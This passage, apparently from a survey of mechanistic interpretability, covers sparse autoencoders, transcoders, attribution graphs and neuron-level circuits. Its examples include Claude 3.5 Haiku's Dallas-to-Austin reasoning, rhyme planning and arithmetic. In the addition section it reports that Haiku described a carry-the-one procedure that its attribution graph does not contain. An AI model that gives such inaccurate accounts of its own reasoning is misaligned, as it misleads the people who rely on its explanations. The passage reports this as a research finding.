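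Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their general features have to work without the specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they showed substantially less absorption than other designs on SAEBench, with competitive reconstruction. But a softer form remains. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that even when the general and specific features are both active, the general one tends to activate more weakly when the specific one activates strongly.

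Another remedy is to change the training text. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced 30% of tokens at random with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. In Matryoshka SAEs with 20 active features, this raised the absorption score (higher is better) from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma-2-2B. With 80 active features, the Gemma score fell from 99.0 to 97.3, so masking seems to help mainly when few features are allowed to be active.

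Sparsity can also push in the opposite direction, so that specific features disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too. In their model, "apple", "banana" and "pear" each consist of a shared "fruit" direction plus a separate direction of length $\alpha$. If $k$ fruits are active and each active feature costs $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single "fruit" feature costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single feature is therefore at least as cheap when

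$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold falls from $2\alpha^2$ with two active fruits to $1.25\alpha^2$ with five, so concepts that often occur together and differ only a little should merge first. In 12 of 16 settings, SAEs trained on simulated data switched at about the point the formula predicts.

The evidence from a language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the entries in Pythia-160M SAEs matched a word family's shared direction, compared with the directions of its members. The results followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. They had switched to this measure after finding that family size dominated their original one, but they settled on its definition before testing it on new families.

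### Comparisons with random networks

An interpretable feature may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature, then used the description to identify the tokens that activated the feature.

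In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the method distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but a random network passes because its activations still depend on the input token.

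Features in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The experiment shows that a good description score is weak evidence of learned computation, but not that features from trained models are meaningless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results for several other interpretability methods.

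*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder directions. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions move at most 37° from where they started. One test swapped the features of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo" and checked whether the model's answer changed for the country but not for the language spoken there.

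| SAE for Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also nearly matched the fully trained one on automatic descriptions, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

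But the soft-frozen directions are far from random. A direction that turns 37° towards an unrelated feature reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines are fairer controls, although half of the SAE was still trained, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

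The frozen baselines came close to the fully trained SAE on sparse probing, which measures how well a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment. With 225 active features, the fully trained and frozen-decoder SAEs both scored 0.70, and the frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.65. In a dictionary of more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance.

A simulation gave clearer evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while learning poor features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs of the right size on them. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature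 activations in this simulation, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing almost all the rare features.

Description scores can rise while reconstruction gets worse. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a random sample of activations with SAEs trained on a deliberately varied sample, which contained more unusual activations. The SAEs trained on the varied sample had better description scores in 79% of comparisons, but those trained on random samples better preserved the model's predictions.

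### Detecting and steering known concepts

A researcher with labelled examples of a known concept can train a linear probe to detect it from the model's raw activations, without an SAE. An SAE computes its features from those same activations, so it can't add information. It could still organise that information so that the concept is easier to learn from few or noisy examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes trained on SAE features in 2025 on more than 100 classification datasets. These probes did better than other methods on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods brought no consistent improvement. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that when detecting harmful intent in requests to a model, probes trained on SAE features generalised worse to new kinds of data than probes trained on raw activations. The team later changed its research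 strategy.

Steering also has a simple alternative, asking for the desired concept in the prompt. On the AxBench benchmark (Wu et al., 2025), prompting steered models better than any tested method that acts on internal activations. SAEs were not competitive even among those methods.

Better training has slightly narrowed the gap in detection. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested their masked SAEs on eight of Kantamneni's datasets whose test data differed from the training data. Masking improved the average score by 1.5% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on raw activations still did better. Their dictionaries had only 4,096 features. Larger ones might do better but would not remove absorption.

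### Looking for unknown concepts

These comparisons all start with a concept that someone has already chosen. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should instead use SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Researchers can't use probes or prompts for this, because they can't label examples of a concept or write a prompt for it until they have thought of it.

The dictionary also doesn't need to be as reliable when it is used for discovery, because researchers can test the hypotheses its features suggest without relying on the SAE. For example, SAE directions led researchers to the circle of weekdays, and they then confirmed its role by changing the model's activations directly. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much if training the SAE with another seed would have produced different suggestions, and running several seeds may even help.

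The same reasoning can't show that something is absent, which Olah's example of "a model will never lie" would require. An SAE without a feature for lying may have missed it because of the SAE's random seed or because the feature is rare. Even when an SAE has such a feature, it may not activate on some kinds of lies.

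## Circuits made of learned features

Learned features are smaller units than attention heads or whole MLP layers, and people can sometimes label them. Any circuit built from them inherits the faults of the dictionary, including missing features and feature absorption, so researchers have to check the circuit against the original model.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term $\epsilon(x)$ for whatever the SAE missed:

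$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

$v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Because the equation is exact, each $f_i$ and each error term can be a node in the model's computation. The team then used gradient-based estimates, mostly integrated gradients, to find the nodes and connections that mattered.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested the method on subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" and not "do". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because some of the nodes are error terms, each of which is a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged performance.

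Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned mainly to detect gender. Its circuit had 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each one, judged that 55 were unrelated to profession, and ablated those. The table gives results on a balanced set of biographies, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender 50% of the time.

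| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair used no labelled example that separated gender from profession. The researchers gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none. Gender is an easy cue to recognise, though, and the researchers might have missed a less familiar one.

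### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. Thousands of non-linear neurons lie between a feature before the layer and a feature after it, so the first feature's effect on the second depends on what else is active.

A transcoder replaces the layer itself. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to find circuits in language models in 2024. If $h$ is the input to an MLP layer, the transcoder computes

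$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The equations are the same as an SAE's, but training compares $\hat m$ with the layer's output instead of its input. Each feature therefore acts like a rarely active neuron that reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that separate transcoders for each layer produced long, repetitive circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven features in a row that all represented Copenhagen. They switched to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output,

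$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty hardly grows once a feature is clearly active. This makes it closer to a count of active features than the L1 penalty is.

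With this design, the seven Copenhagen features collapsed into features at layer 1. But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer version does not show. If this strengthening also happens in the original model, the shorter circuit misdescribes how that model works.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder used 235 features per token on average and had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

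### From a model to an attribution graph

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. However, each layer's errors feed into the next, and a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor guide to how the original works.

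Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a more exact version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention weights, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the gap between each MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They then froze the weights and scaling factors at their recorded values and added each gap back as an "error node". The resulting model has exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. The outputs would match even if the transcoder were bad, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

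Freezing makes the effect of one feature on another linear, as fixed attention weights did in Elhage and colleagues' attention-only models. The score of a feature, before its threshold, is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and an attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

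$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\mathsf T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ maps the written vector from the source's token position to the target's, summing over every path through the frozen heads and the residual stream.

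Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) at one layer. A single head attends from the target feature's position to the source's with a weight of 0.5, and its OV circuit turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). If the target reads in the direction (1, 3), the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If a token embedding adds 1 and an error node adds −0.5, the target's score is 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and divides each by the total arriving at the same node. The three inputs in the example become 67%, 22% and 11%. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

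$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves around a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used 95% for edges. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

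A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the experimenter changes a group of features in that model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, and checks whether later features and the model's answer change as the graph predicts. Setting the features to zero often has too little effect, perhaps because they capture only part of the mechanism. Some agreement with the graph is automatic because the experimenter keeps attention frozen and fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects within that range to match. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence because the method doesn't guarantee them.

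### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might simply have seen Dallas and Austin together often enough. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the answer through a graph with these steps:

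1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
3. The Texas features and the general capital features both activate features that promote "Austin".

The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both this shortcut and the route through Texas. The label "Texas" omits some detail. One feature in that group responds to text about Texas law and government, and the researchers included it because only its connection with the state mattered here.

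They then changed each group in the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weaken and general capital features barely change. The model names other state capitals. |
| Suppress "capital" | General capital features weaken and Texas features barely change. |
| Suppress the general capital features | The model gives answers that are not capitals. |
| Replace Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento". |

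The California features came from a second graph, for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping in these features is the most convincing of the tests because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that relied only on the shortcut would not be expected to name California's capital. Swapping in features for places that were not US states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

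### Planning a rhyme

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the word "like", where they promoted features for comparisons. The model was apparently choosing words that would lead to "rabbit".

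Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line suited to "habit". When the researchers also added a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" features made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

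The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The Haiku model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for the words it plans.

Open models show less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both caused it to produce that word and shaped the words before it. The largest model met this standard on short sentences. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" led it to write "an" instead of "a". Ablating such features made mistakes more likely on sentences that needed "an" but had almost no effect on those that needed "a".

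The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed couplets about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words had. The model kept track of the rhyme sound but did not choose earlier words to lead up to a particular rhyming word. Its size may explain the difference from Haiku, since planning on the simpler tasks increased with scale, but the models also differ in their training.

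### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for "36+59=" shows parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another works out the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

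The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network needs such entries. Before its threshold, a feature's score is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second. If $s(x, y)$ is the score for $x + y$, then

$$s(1,4) + s(2,3) = s(1,3) + s(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is supposed to detect sums of 5, so both scores on the left are above its threshold. At least one score on the right must then be above it too, and the feature will wrongly activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, so the network needs an intermediate step.

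Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 left the size estimate mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The experiments support the claim that the model estimates size and computes the last digit on separate paths better than they support this explanation of how it gets the last digit.

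The model uses the same table entry, the feature for 6 plus 9, outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, it predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it had found the answer to 36 + 59, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph contains no such procedure. The model had learned to describe addition from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

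Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled several addition features when they had only ordinary passages to go on. For example, they took the feature for 6 plus 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Researchers can't list every possible input for a topic such as refusing harmful requests, so labels there are probably less accurate.

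### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter and cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. When the team scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Nothing leads into an error node, so the team could not trace the refusal back to the request.

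The frozen model also responds to changes differently from the original. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the 18-layer model's graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. That supports using the graphs to suggest individual connections. When the researchers disturbed the whole state of both models, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the differences grew rapidly over the following layers. Long chains of connections in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

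Graphs also leave out inactive features, although switching a feature off can decide the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This suppression is the key step when Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, but a graph of active features does not show it. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

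Each graph is also limited to a single prompt. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds two particular numbers but not how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers had found that models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, and the review warns that transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate entries in a lookup table.

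Combining graphs is difficult because different prompts use different features for the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also tried reading connections directly from the weights, which do not depend on the prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

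Millions of features share the residual stream, so many unrelated pairs have large values of $V_{st}$ by chance. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret. But this weighting also hides inhibition, since a feature that suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as the one it suppresses.

### Tracing attention

A graph built with frozen attention weights doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph had an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but didn't show why a head attended to the first "Sally". Earlier work on induction heads had explained more about this kind of attention than the graph did.

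In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method. If SAEs split the residual stream at the query and key positions into features, a head's attention score before the softmax splits into pairs of features. Writing vectors as rows and leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$,

$$x_q W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T} x_k^{\mathsf T} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T} v_j^{\mathsf T} + \text{bias and error terms}$$

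A large term means that feature $i$ at the query position and feature $j$ at the key position together increase the head's attention to the key position. The researchers call this a QK attribution.

They also need to know which heads carry an edge of the graph. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially. With 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can pass through one head or none at each, which gives $13^5$, or about 370,000, combinations. The team avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge is then

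$$a_s\, a_t\; \alpha^h_{t,s}\; v_s W_V^h W_O^h v_t^{\mathsf T}$$

where $\alpha^h_{t,s}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The cost of this choice is that effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, which transcoders had achieved.

In the Aunt Sally example, one set of heads copied "Aunt" to the token "Sally" because features for first names at the query position matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key position. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated. Together, the two sets of heads follow the basic steps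 of an induction head, but they match meanings as well as particular tokens.

On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attended to features that marked an option as correct. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes hid how the model had decided that 1945 was correct.

The most surprising case was the question of whether a banana is yellow. The team expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and other heads did so when they clashed. Changing "yellow" to "red" only in the queries of these heads reversed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

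A QK attribution explains a score, but the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores at other positions too. The method does not automatically identify which positions a head avoided, or why. There may also be too many heads to examine. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces their number by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Explaining 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads on average, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions, than in the original model.

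### Open tools and their scores

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, a library for making attribution graphs of open models, and EleutherAI released another called Attribute. The website Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without running a model themselves, and users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint review. According to the review, this work reproduced many of the original findings, though error nodes often blocked the important circuits and small models gave less interesting results.

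Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. If every node gets 90% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.9, but on a path of three steps only 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence can be traced back to the tokens.

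This is why cross-layer transcoders, which have shorter paths, improve the replacement score more than they improve completeness, as the first two rows of the table show. Only those two rows are directly comparable, because the scores otherwise come from different models and prompts.

| Source | Model and method | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | 18-layer model, per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
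| Ameisen and colleagues, same prompt | 18-layer model, cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge*, 2026 | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The last row comes from Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), who released a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves slightly on these designs by letting the number of active features vary between layers. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over a fixed number per layer. Neuronpedia applies stricter versions of both scores to simplified graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines these versions to count only features that someone has placed in a group.

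A replacement model's score does not reliably indicate how well it predicts. When contributors to the joint review trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's output probabilities, the KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Agreement on the next token depends heavily on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for the smallest Qwen-3 model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on prompts from the specific tasks under study. The 50% agreement for the 18-layer model was measured on varied text for which the original model's predictions were uncertain.

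The compute needed to learn features has kept most open work on small models. Draye and colleagues trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 GPU-hours. They add that using the model's own neurons as nodes would avoid this training, although neurons did worse than transcoder features in their tests.

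## Circuits traced through the model's own neurons

Tracing circuits through a model's own neurons requires no learned dictionary and leaves no error nodes for the MLP layers. Researchers had moved to learned features because neurons seemed hard to interpret and seemed to need much larger circuits. In 2026, several teams argued that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage, and some concluded that learned dictionaries may be unnecessary.

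### Gated neurons and their two signs

The neurons described so far take one dot product with the residual stream. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models have gated neurons, which take two. In the common SwiGLU design, neuron $i$ computes

$$g_i = w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero, so $g_i$ works as a gate on $u_i$. If $g_i$ is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, and the activation is about 5.7 when $u_i$ is 2 and −5.7 when $u_i$ is −2. If $g_i$ is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and the same two values of $u_i$ give only about −0.3 and 0.3.

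A negative activation adds the opposite of the neuron's output vector to the stream. The two signs also respond to different inputs. When the gate is open, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$, and

$$g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big]$$

A large positive activation therefore requires the residual stream to point along the sum of the two input directions, and a large negative one requires it to point along the gate direction minus the other input direction. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note that these two combinations are roughly perpendicular, and they count each neuron as two features, one per sign. Pooling the signs may make a neuron with one role per sign appear to have two unrelated roles.

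### An agreement circuit of about 100 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found two reasons why neurons had looked worse than SAE features. The first was that earlier circuit studies had used the entries of the vector an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, instead of its neuron activations. Unlike neurons, those entries are not natural units of the network. Switching to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

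The second reason was the attribution method. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models, so the team used RelP (relevance patching), which another group developed at the same time. Like an attribution graph, RelP freezes the attention weights and scaling factors at their values for the prompt. It also freezes part of SiLU, treating $1/(1+e^{-g})$ as a constant $s$, so that a neuron's activation becomes $s\,g\,u$. If $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is the altered one and $m$ is the lead of the right verb over the wrong one, the score of neuron $v$ is

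$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

The product $s\,g\,u$ would be counted twice, because multiplying $g$ by the slope with respect to $g$ gives the whole activation, and doing the same for $u$ gives it again. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas the team's version of integrated gradients needed ten.

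The team tested circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, on the subject–verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues. A good circuit had to preserve the model's preference for the correct verb when the researchers set all other neurons to their average activations, and ablating the circuit had to eliminate that preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. About 200 passed both tests almost perfectly, performing as well as the features of SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

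The connections between neurons are much less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. RelP's advantage is smaller for whole heads and layers. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's tasks for Llama 3.1, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both had an average distance score of 0.08.

Arora and colleagues also returned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used RelP to identify 257 neurons, then selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups similar to those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the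 activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

These interventions support the labels, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons after reading their descriptions, with the expected groups already in mind. Steering a sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer. One of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

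### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons are good units, a transcoder might learn features that match them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in 13 open transcoders. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely matched those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary, but in late layers they accounted for around half of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

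Neuron features were also more stable across training seeds than other features. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different seeds, had only 22,000 features in common. That is close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480, which counts each neuron's positive and negative signs separately. About half of the shared features were neuron features, rising to 78% for transcoders with 32,000 features.

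Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features predicted a model's behaviour better than its most active neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result, then reversed it by training a single linear map to correct the output of the neurons they kept. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers trained the map partly to match the model's predictions, which would give it an advantage over any transcoder trained only for reconstruction.

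Transcoders were better than neurons at finding narrow concepts. The researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked the passage that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature was active on the phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. In Gemma 3 4B, three polysemantic neurons responded to "red", while a transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into cleaner features for the colour. The researchers are not sure whether the model itself uses such combinations.

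### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which proposed that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. In an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the evidence for this explanation was misleading. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across these neurons for later ones to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

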